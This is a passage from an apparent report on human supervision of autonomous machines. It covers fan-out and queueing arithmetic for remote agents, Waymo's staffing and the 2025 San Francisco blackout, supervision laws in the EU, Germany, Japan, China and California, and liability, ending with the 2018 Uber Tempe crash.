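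The disagreement is mainly about whether progress with a driver predicts performance without one. It might, if Tesla can identify every intervention that prevented a crash and simulate what would have happened without it. That is harder with customers than with trained specialists, because customers take over for many reasons, including impatience, and miss some mistakes. Waymo's approach has much better evidence behind it so far. Tesla's could still succeed, but convincing evidence would have to come from the miles and crashes of its driverless cars.

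## How many machines one person can support

Removing the driver from a car saves on wages only if each remote agent can support many cars. If every robotaxi needed its own agent, the company would still be paying one person per car, plus the cost of the sensors and computers.

### Neglect time and interaction effort

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. *Neglect time* ($NT$) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. *Interaction effort* ($IE$) is roughly the time the operator spends on the robot before she can leave it again. Each robot takes up a share $IE/(IE+NT)$ of her time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

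$$FO = \frac{NT + IE}{IE} = \frac{NT}{IE} + 1$$

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up 10% of a person's time, so one person can support 10 such robots. This number is called the fan-out. A teleoperated arm needs a person almost constantly, so its fan-out is about 1.

The formula treats interaction effort as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich expect it to rise with the number of robots. The operator has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and express that as a command. Software can choose the robot, but it may keep sending her to one that she should abandon because it has a broken wheel. Olsen and Goodrich think the need to understand each new situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots become.

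Neglect time can also be misleading. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so its neglect time rises even though it gets less done. And an operator who doesn't trust a robot will check on it long before it needs help. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore distinguish how long the robot can manage alone from how long the person believes it can. In their experiment, the two most common older models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The more people misjudged how long a robot could manage alone, the further fan-out fell below its potential.

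### Twenty robots and one operator

In an illustrative warehouse, each picking robot attempts 600 picks an hour, fails at 1% of them and needs 30 seconds of remote help after each failure. Each robot therefore needs help six times an hour, for a total of 180 seconds. That is 5% of one person's time, so 20 robots would take up all of it. The fan-out formula gives the same answer, because each ten-minute cycle contains 570 seconds of independent work and 30 seconds of help. Six requests an hour is realistic, since the figures from Plus One Robotics work out at about seven per robot if its robots ran day and night.

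Because real failures bunch together, twenty robots do not keep one operator fully occupied. That would require them to fail in turn, each just as she finished with the last. If failures come at random and some take longer to fix than others, a standard queueing calculation gives an average of about 16.5 working robots, instead of the 19 that the simple arithmetic implies. On average, between two and three robots are waiting for the operator, and a stuck robot waits about 93 seconds for 30 seconds of help. With ten robots, the average wait drops to about 21 seconds, but the operator is idle for half of her shift.

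The person supporting the machines also needs breaks. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch, according to its letter to Senator Markey. Together, the breaks and lunch take 80 minutes a shift.

### Waymo's 43 cars per agent

Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, 3,000 vehicles and over four million miles of driving a week. Two ratios follow:

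- 3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 vehicles per agent.
- 70 agents × 168 hours in a week = 11,760 agent-hours, and 4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour.

We can't tell from either ratio how often the cars request help, because nobody outside Waymo knows how busy the agents are. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds. If agents are busy half the time, each handles 60 requests an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles driven. If they are busy only 5% of the time, each handles six an hour, or one for every 57 miles.

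The first ratio also counts cars that are parked or charging. The fleet averaged only about eight miles per vehicle-hour over the whole week. The 70 agents include the team that deals with crashes and the police, so fewer than 70 were answering routine requests. The figures are already old. Waymo served six cities in February, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) put the number at 15 by August.

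Goldman Sachs estimates that the industry has six vehicles for each remote worker and could have 26 by 2035, Wong reports in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. Waymo's ratio is much higher, at 43, possibly because Goldman is counting everyone on the payroll instead of only those on duty. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts that average 42 hours a week, so staffing one desk around the clock takes four of them. With the same shifts, Waymo would employ about 280 agents, or one for every 11 vehicles. Companies with small fleets would have fewer vehicles per agent, since somebody has to be on duty even if only a few cars are out.

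### The chance of having to wait

Telephone companies had the same staffing problem with their operators. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published a solution in 1917, now called the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait:

$$P_W = \frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^k}{k!} + \frac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\frac{N}{N-A}}$$

- $P_W$ is the probability that a request has to wait because every agent is busy.
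- $N$ is the number of agents.
- $A$ is the *offered load*, meaning the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average time each one takes, in hours. It equals the number of agents the requests would keep busy on average.

If $h$ is the average time an agent spends on a request, the average wait across all requests is $P_W \times h/(N-A)$. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that their lengths vary at random, and that every vehicle waits for its answer.

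An illustrative centre has ten agents and 840 cars. Each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds, so the offered load is 840 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 7.

| Requests per hour | Offered load | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | 7 | 22% | 2 seconds |
| 1,080 | 9 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 1,176 | 9.8 | 93% | 139 seconds |
| 1,200 or more | 10 or more | Approaches 100% | Grows without limit |

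The first row shows why companies pool their agents. With a single agent who is busy 70% of the time, the average wait would be 70 seconds. With ten equally busy agents who can each take any request, it would be about two seconds.

In the last rows, going from 840 to 1,080 requests adds 18 seconds to the average wait, but the next 96 requests add two minutes. As $A$ approaches $N$, the term $N-A$ shrinks towards zero and the wait grows without limit. When $A$ exceeds $N$, the agents fall behind by $(A-N)/h$ requests per unit of time. Even when $A$ equals $N$, the queue keeps growing in the long run, because agents lose time in quiet moments and have no spare capacity to make it up.

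An event that made every car send just one extra request an hour would double the load to 14 and overload this centre. The agents can answer 20 requests a minute and 28 would arrive, so the queue would initially grow by eight cars a minute. Because waiting cars send no new requests, the queue would level off at around 240 stopped cars, each waiting about 12 minutes.

To keep the chance of waiting near 22% during the surge, the centre would need 18 agents instead of ten. On an ordinary day those 18 would be busy only 39% of the time. The company can't wait until a surge starts to hire the extra eight. At Pony.ai, according to Wong, new staff train for about a month and then typically work under one-to-one supervision for another six. Zoox can call in more staff or transfer work between centres, but its letter also describes a faster remedy, making fewer robotaxis available.

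### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark on major roads, police directed traffic, and the city advised people to stay at home.

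A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it may first request confirmation from a remote agent. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was small, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The check worked in smaller outages, when only a few cars met dark lights at once. In a larger outage, hundreds of cars met them on the same afternoon, and all their requests went to the same pool of agents.

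Waymo (2026) gives the most detailed account, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to agents rose far above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer. Waymo gives no reason for the timing, although the sun was setting and the streets were getting more congested. Some cars stood at dark intersections until an agent answered, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

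According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles. He asked Waymo to take the cars off the road immediately, and the company complied.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. By California's definition, they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably mistook stops for vehicles.

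The harm depended more on where the cars stopped than on how many stops there were. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People retrieved cars manually at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of the cars themselves. The surge also made Waymo slow to answer its hotline for first responders, which delayed people trying to report the problems.

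The cars made the queue worse by blocking each other. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order. A pool that sends each request to the next available agent isn't designed for that. Erlang's formula doesn't cover it either, because it assumes that callers' problems are unrelated.

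The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which supports his view. But the rule that made a car wait for confirmation was part of the system's design, and it was safe only while agents were free to answer. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an agent replies, but its filing says they waited at dark signals. The average number of requests therefore matters less in an emergency than the number a car can't resolve alone.

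Waymo has since added an automatic alert that tells staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as being in a blackout, which gives the cars there more context, so they request fewer confirmations. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described better training for its hotline staff and a way to prioritise urgent problems.

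These changes would probably prevent a repeat of the same event. They would help less after an earthquake, when cars might send thousands of different requests for help with rubble, closed bridges and crowds while the mobile network was failing. Outsiders can't judge whether Waymo has enough staff for that. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused in January to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the figures three weeks later. At the March hearing, it declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or to say when it would increase capacity.

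### What the work demands of people

Queueing formulas assume that a person handles every request equally quickly and accurately. Research on remote operation gives reasons to doubt this, but it doesn't give a reliable number of vehicles per person. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites an argument that one person can't support one vehicle while overseeing a whole fleet, because understanding each situation takes too much attention. It separates a fleet manager, who looks for abnormalities across many vehicles, from a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. A fleet manager who takes over a vehicle becomes its remote operator, and somebody else then has to watch the fleet.

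*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, treats the maximum number of vehicles per operator as an open question. It also raises the burden of switching between vehicles, and how many extra operators a centre needs when one vehicle takes up someone's full attention. If one of an operator's ten vehicles needs her for 20 minutes, nobody is available for the other nine unless she belongs to a pool of operators who can cover for her.

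Waymo avoids part of this problem because its agents work from a pool and don't each oversee a fixed group of cars. An agent who feels tired can log out, and the software reassigns the work.

Surges also change the kind of work remote staff do. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars pulled over on their own, as designed. A remote worker then spent several hours checking that each one had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside, Wong reports. On ordinary days she now spends much of her shift reminding riders to fasten seat belts and close doors. As Pony.ai's software needs less help with driving, its staff spend more of their time on passengers, and better driving software doesn't necessarily make passengers' calls shorter or less frequent.

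### When it pays to automate further

The savings from each improvement in fan-out shrink quickly. This table assumes, for illustration, that a remote worker costs $30 an hour.

| Machines per person | Supervision cost per machine-hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 |
| 5 | $6.00 |
| 20 | $1.50 |
| 40 | $0.75 |
| 100 | $0.30 |

If remote staff cost $30 an hour, going from one machine per person to five saves $24 per machine-hour, while going from 20 to 40 saves 75 cents. Suppose that engineers must halve the warehouse robots' failure rate to get from 20 to 40, and that each robot runs 6,000 hours a year. The saving is $450,000 a year for a company with 100 robots and $45 million for one with 10,000. The engineering costs about the same for both, so the small company may reasonably keep its operators while the large one automates. If remote staff cost $10 an hour, both savings fall by two-thirds,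 and more companies would do better to keep their operators.

The same sums suggest that remote assistance is already a small part of the cost of a robotaxi ride. At $30 an hour and 340 miles per agent-hour, it would cost Waymo about nine cents a mile. But robotaxis also need people to clean, charge, repair and retrieve them. In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) built a cost model from observations of working services, documents and 27 expert interviews. They found that labour remained a significant cost, although robotaxis were cheaper to operate than traditional taxis. Costs rose sharply when each worker supported few vehicles, but companies reached economies of scale fairly quickly, which fits the table above.

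Kaplan and colleagues estimate that replacing taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, and that the remaining jobs would shift towards higher wages. That leaves 24 to 43 robotaxi jobs for every 100 taxi jobs, far more than remote assistance alone would need. The estimate depends on how services operated when they built the model, and staffing has probably changed since.

When waiting for an answer does damage, operator wages are a poor guide to which requests to automate. A parcel robot that stands still for 93 seconds loses about 15 picks, and a company can weigh that loss against the cost of another operator. When a robotaxi waits in front of a fire engine, the harm falls on other people, so the company has less reason to pay for spare agents. Automating a request then makes sense even if people could answer it cheaply, provided that the software is at least as reliable.

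Requests about dark traffic lights were good candidates for automation because they were nearly identical, arrived together and came from cars that were blocking the road. A request about a strange hand-written sign is a much worse candidate, since the sign may never appear again and an engineer would have to anticipate it. Each answer from a person also makes automation a little easier. Motional, for example, trains its system on paths that its agents have reviewed, so that its cars will need less help later.

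Companies usually automate the easy requests first, so the workload falls more slowly than the number of requests. If half of the warehouse robots' failures take 15 seconds to fix and half take 45, removing the short ones halves the number of requests but cuts the operator's work by only 25%. One person could then support about 27 robots, not the 40 expected from halving the requests, and would handle only the hard ones.

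## Laws and standards that require human supervision

Lawmakers have begun to require supervision, partly because other people bear much of the harm when a robotaxi has to wait for help. Older laws mostly assumed that a machine had a driver or operator, so newer ones have to specify who supervises a machine that has neither, and what that person must be able to see and do.

Requiring a supervisor doesn't guarantee that she can prevent harm. She needs information about what the machine is doing, enough time to act, authority over the machine (including a working control) and the competence to make a good decision. Even an expert with a perfect video feed and a stop button can't prevent a collision if she first sees the hazard half a second before impact.

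### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It sets safety requirements for the design of machines sold or first used in the EU. It excludes road vehicles that come under the EU's separate approval law, as well as aircraft. It therefore covers warehouse robots and self-driving dumpers in quarries, but not robotaxis.

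Section 3.2.4 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation covers autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, the manufacturer must include a supervisory function so that a person can monitor the machine remotely without watching it constantly. HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communications equipment, presents this mainly as a requirement for safe remote stopping.

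The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and where it is moving. The machine must also alert her to present or imminent dangers that need her intervention. She can stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. She can restart a machine such as a quarry dumper remotely only if she can see the area around it, directly or on camera, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not operate while the supervisory function is off.

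These rules deal well with information and authority, but they are design rules, so they don't limit how many machines one person supervises. A dumper could send excellent alerts to an employee who is already busy with 80 others. EU member states may add rules to protect workers using the machines, provided that these don't lead to modifications that conflict with the Regulation.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

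Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, bring it to a safe stop, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

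The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, as *The National Law Review* reported that month.

Article 14 will probably apply directly to few commercial robots. Cars and drones have their own approval laws, which the EU can later adapt to the Act's requirements. In other machines, AI generally counts as high-risk only if it performs a safety function and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. If a picking robot uses a neural network to choose its grasps and a simple certified controller to stop the arm, the network probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because safety doesn't depend on it.

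The Act doesn't specify how much time an overseer must have, and knowing about automation bias doesn't eliminate it. In Trent Victor's test-track experiment, some drivers hit obstacles they were looking at, despite reminders to watch the road and explicit instructions about the system's limits.

### Technical supervisors in Germany, Japan and China

Germany changed its road traffic law in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in regular service within approved areas. Each vehicle must have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can deactivate its automated system and approve its manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

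Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a broken-down van and can pass it only by crossing a solid line, which would break a traffic rule. The shuttle must stop safely, propose manoeuvres and send the supervisor enough data to judge them. It must contact her with enough time to spare. If she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the shuttle must not carry it out and must remain in a safe state. It must also reach a safe state by itself if the connection fails.

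The German rules address all four of the supervisor's needs more explicitly than most rules do, but they may require the wrong kind of competence. The ordinance that implemented the law in 2022 originally required an engineering degree or a technician's certificate. An engineering degree helps someone diagnose a fault but has little to do with reading a confusing street scene.

Since April 2023, Japan has required the operator of a driverless service to obtain a permit and appoint a supervisor, who may be on board or at a remote monitoring station. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment works and end the automated operation if it doesn't. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will also require a licensed operator for journeys without a driver.

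China's 2023 trial guidelines set a minimum of one remote safety worker for every three driverless taxis. Pony.ai said in 2025 that it was aiming for about 30 cars per remote assistant, so either local authorities allow exceptions or the guideline has little force.

### California's rules today

California requires a safety driver in the first phase of a company's road tests. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2026) describes rules the department adopted in April. A company must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy cars commercially. For heavy trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles in each phase.

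If a car drove 50,000 miles without an injury crash, its true rate could still be as high as 60 such crashes per million miles by the rule of three, about 16 times Waymo's estimate for human drivers. This means 50,000 miles of testing is only enough to identify a very dangerous car, so the decision to remove the driver has to depend mainly on the safety case, which the company must also submit.

For vehicles with no driver inside, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, much as SAE International does. Remote drivers need a state permit, three years with a valid licence, and a record with no more than one violation point. The company must also assess their risk of fatigue. Remote assistants may handle only the types of request for which the company has trained and certified them. Both must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its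 current path and keep it there. Each company decides how many assistants to have available, but must explain how it chooses that number. These requirements apply to commercial services as well as tests.

Separate rules cover how autonomous vehicle companies in California must respond to police, firefighters and other emergency officials. They apply from 1 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). A human operator must answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice link that lets an official beside it talk to a person who can immobilise the car, let the official move it or move it as directed. Officials can also order cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet.

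The 30-second limit would have made a difference in the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo was slow to answer its hotline. In *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, Senator Dave Cortese's office cites delays of up to 53 minutes. However, answering the phone faster would not by itself remove a disabled car from the road.

### SB 1246 and the people it puts on the street

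Governor Gavin Newsom signed Cortese's bill, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, and its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, argues for the bill on behalf of California's cities. He points out that companies had no duty to provide help on the scene when their vehicles crashed or blocked a road, which could leave local emergency crews to deal with the vehicles.

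As enacted, *SB 1246* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates the role of *local incident technician*, who goes to the vehicle on the company's behalf. The company must send a technician immediately if it learns that a crash or other incident has immobilised a car, or if an emergency official requests one. The technician must have the authority and ability to move the car by hand or have it towed. If a shared fault disables many cars at once, the company must also tell local authorities where they are.

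The law doesn't yet set how quickly technicians must arrive. The motor-vehicle department has until July 2028 to adopt guidelines, which should take account of the location, the traffic and the type of incident. Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch a technician as required, and for up to $10,000 for each vehicle that interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes begin when an official requests a technician, so any delay before the request doesn't count.

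Companies must send the department quarterly records of technicians' response times, crashes, obstructions and immobilised vehicles, and the department must publish a summary for each company. The listed records don't include how often cars request remote assistance, how often the response changes the car's plan or how often the response is wrong, so the figures that Senator Markey asked for could remain secret.

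SB 1246 also requires remote staff to be able to respond "immediately" to every request for their support, unless a wider telecommunications failure has cut the car's connection. A power cut like San Francisco's wouldn't excuse slow answers if the phone network still worked, but an earthquake that knocked out the network would. Read literally, "immediately" may be impossible to guarantee, because even a centre with spare agents will keep some cars waiting briefly. The law doesn't specify a maximum wait, and a court might well forgive a few seconds but not ten minutes.

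### The case against fixed ratios and location rules

Earlier versions of SB 1246 were much more prescriptive. One required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles and a technician on the scene within ten minutes. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments relaxed these requirements to one worker for every five vehicles and arrival within 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. The final law has neither a staffing ratio nor an arrival time. According to Legal 500's article, the industry didn't actively support the bill, but the amendments appear to have met at least some of its concerns.

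*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, argues against the original limits. It says that a ratio ignores how often vehicles request help, and that applying the same ratio to remote drivers and remote assistants makes no sense because their jobs are so different. It also objects to a ten-minute limit that would apply regardless of distance or traffic.

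Requiring a fixed ratio of staff to cars could be very expensive. Waymo had 3,000 cars in early 2026, so a rule of one person for every three cars would have required 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. At $30 an hour, the annual cost would have been about $263 million, compared with $18 million. Most of the extra staff would have had almost nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Extra agents would have been useful in the blackout, however. If each of the 829 cars in the affected area had sent one 30-second request at the same moment, 70 free agents would have needed about six minutes to answer them all. With one agent for every three cars, about 276 agents could have answered them in a minute and a half. Waymo could get much of the same benefit more cheaply if its cars handled dark traffic lights by themselves or parked before a queue built up, but neither improvement would help it meet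 a required ratio.

A standard for waiting times would be better than a ratio. The department could set one limit for ordinary days and another for a simulated emergency in which every car in a city requests help at once. Companies could then meet the standard with better software, more staff or a smaller fleet. SB 1246's requirement of an immediate response is fairly close to this, but it needs numerical limits and a test.

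Location rules are easier to justify for remote drivers than for assistants, because a remote driver's delay directly affects when the car brakes. In June 2026 the Assembly Transportation Committee described a version of SB 1246 that would have required assistants and technicians, as well as remote drivers, to be in the United States and hold a California licence. The final law's introductory findings still call for anyone who gives vehicles remote input to be in the United States, but its binding section requires this only of remote drivers, who must also hold a licence valid for driving in California. Waymo can therefore continue to use its assistants in the Philippines.

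Even for remote drivers, a limit on delay would address the danger more directly than a rule keeping them in the country, since a poor connection from Texas can be slower than a good one from Mexico. The best argument for the rule is probably enforcement, because California can check an American driving record and question a witness in Texas much more easily than it can do either abroad.

### Federal rules in the United States

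No federal rule specifies who must supervise a driverless car, although the FAA's proposed Part 108 would specify this for drones. Some federal rules depend on a person being present without mentioning supervision. For example, truck drivers who stop on the roadside must put out warning triangles. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that an autonomous-trucking company has asked for a five-year exemption to use beacons on the cab instead.

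The road-safety regulator is also removing requirements that make sense only for human drivers. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes an October proposal to stop requiring some manual controls for lights in automated vehicles. The proposal would also let manufacturers fit standard cyan lamps to help police officers recognise these vehicles.

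On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". It called for meetings with developers by the end of the month and threatened enforcement. It treats the problem mainly as a failure of the vehicles to detect and respond to emergencies, which is sensible because a car that doesn't recognise a fire scene is unlikely to request help before driving into it.

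NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* announces that the agency has begun developing performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major guidance for their developers since 2017. Federal safety standards must be objective, so a test of whether a car recognises an emergency scene would need to give the same result each time. Such a test is much harder to design than a test of braking distance.

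The Department of Transportation's national strategy, published on 3 September 2026, creates no binding duties. In it, the department promises an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on performance standards. Agencies usually use such notices to collect views before they draft a rule, so binding standards are probably years away.

Congress has not passed a law on remote assistance. In a letter of 31 March, Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate the practice because companies' standards and staff qualifications vary widely. He had also promised a bill. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill in August that would require an emergency hotline and a federal rule on how vehicles must support first responders. Legal 500 considers it unlikely to advance in this Congress, though lawmakers could include it in a later transport bill.

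### Which duties are likely to prevent harm

The rules differ most in how they deal with time.

| Rule | Information | Time | Authority | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Complete view and alerts | Warning of impending danger, with no set margin | Stop, restart or move to safety | Left to other laws |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Enough to understand and interpret the system | No set margin | Override and stop | Training and competence required |
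| Germany's technical supervisor | Data and proposed manoeuvres | A "sufficient" margin | Approve manoeuvres or deactivate | Professional qualifications |
| California's remote assistants | Awareness of the fleet, for those who answer emergency calls | "Immediate" response from 2028 | Stop the vehicle and keep it stopped | Training for each type of request |

Requirements for human supervision probably help most after a machine has stopped. A fire captain facing a stalled robotaxi knows what she needs and usually has a minute to explain it, but she can't control the car. The voice link that California requires connects her to someone who can, and from 2028 a technician will come if remote help fails. These requirements are likely to shorten some delays.

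Supervision requirements are much less effective when a moving car makes a mistake with high confidence. None of the powers on California's list would have given an operator enough time to intervene in the 2023 Cruise crash, and Level 2 drivers can also have too little time. UN Regulation 157 addresses this problem at Level 3 with a ten-second takeover period.

Qualifications don't guarantee a right answer either. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin came from an agent in Michigan, so even the stricter location rule wouldn't have prevented it. A German-style check for dangerous manoeuvres might also have missed it.

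Regulators may also accept a supervisor as a substitute for a better machine. In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't perform the required oversight, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed software. Most of this evidence concerns office decisions, and a remote assistant who is asked a narrow question has an easier job than an official reviewing a risk score. But a regulator could still treat a company's phone staff as sufficient reason to approve a car that can't recognise emergency scenes.

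California will soon be able to test whether its technician rule, which begins in July 2028, shortens the time that stopped cars block the road. Its motor-vehicle department already requires reports of immobilised vehicles, so it should have a baseline. Researchers could measure how blockage times change after the rule begins and compare that with the change in cities in other states where the same companies operate without the rule. They should look at the longest delays as well as the average, because a few very long blockages may cause most of the harm. To find out whether the training rules make remote assistants more accurate, the department would also have to collect their error rates.

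## Who is liable when a supervised machine does harm

The driver or her insurer usually pays when an ordinary car injures someone, but several parties may be responsible when a supervised machine does: the person who was meant to watch it, her employer, the company that runs it and the company that built it. Courts can divide the cost among them, and prosecutors may separately charge someone with a crime.

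### Negligence, defective products and crimes

*Negligence* means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. The injured person has to show that this more likely than not happened. An employer normally has to pay for harm caused by its employees' negligence at work, a rule called *vicarious liability*. The employer can also be negligent itself, for instance by giving one person too many machines to supervise.

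*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. In the United States, the defect may be a fault in one unit, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. Cases involving supervised machines are mostly about design, for example whether a better driver-monitoring camera would have made the car safer at a reasonable cost. A driver's carelessness doesn't necessarily excuse the manufacturer, because a sensible designer expects some drivers to be careless.

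*Criminal liability* leads to punishment, not compensation. A prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt and normally has to show something worse than an ordinary mistake, such as ignoring a serious risk.

The supervisor's role affects who is likely to pay.

| Person's role | What she has to do | Who is likely to pay if she fails or the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a Level 2 car | Watch the road throughout | She or her insurer, and the manufacturer if its design contributed |
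| Employed safety driver | Watch the road throughout | Her employer, for her negligence and its own |
| Level 3 user | Take over when the car requests it | The manufacturer for the car's mistakes, or the user if she ignores the request |
| Remote assistant | Give careful answers | The company that runs the service, and the developer if the software contributed |
| Remote driver | Drive carefully | Her employer, much as for a delivery driver |
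| Factory worker | Follow safety procedures | The employer's insurance, and the robot's maker if the robot was defective |

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

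NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and video from a camera that faced Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she was stationary or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
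| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path, and planned to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency, but held back from braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began to steer |

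Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no direction of travel even though she was walking steadily across the road. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers had encountered people doing so.

Uber had limited how hard the software could brake, and by 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than the limit allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second. The delay was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms and give the safety driver time to take over, but the software didn't alert her when it began. When the delay ended, the car still didn't brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision, not if it would just make one less severe.

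The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin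 to respond in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had made it less likely that anyone would notice Vasquez's inattention. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the video from the cameras inside the cars. Even so, in less than a year it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine of them. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager.

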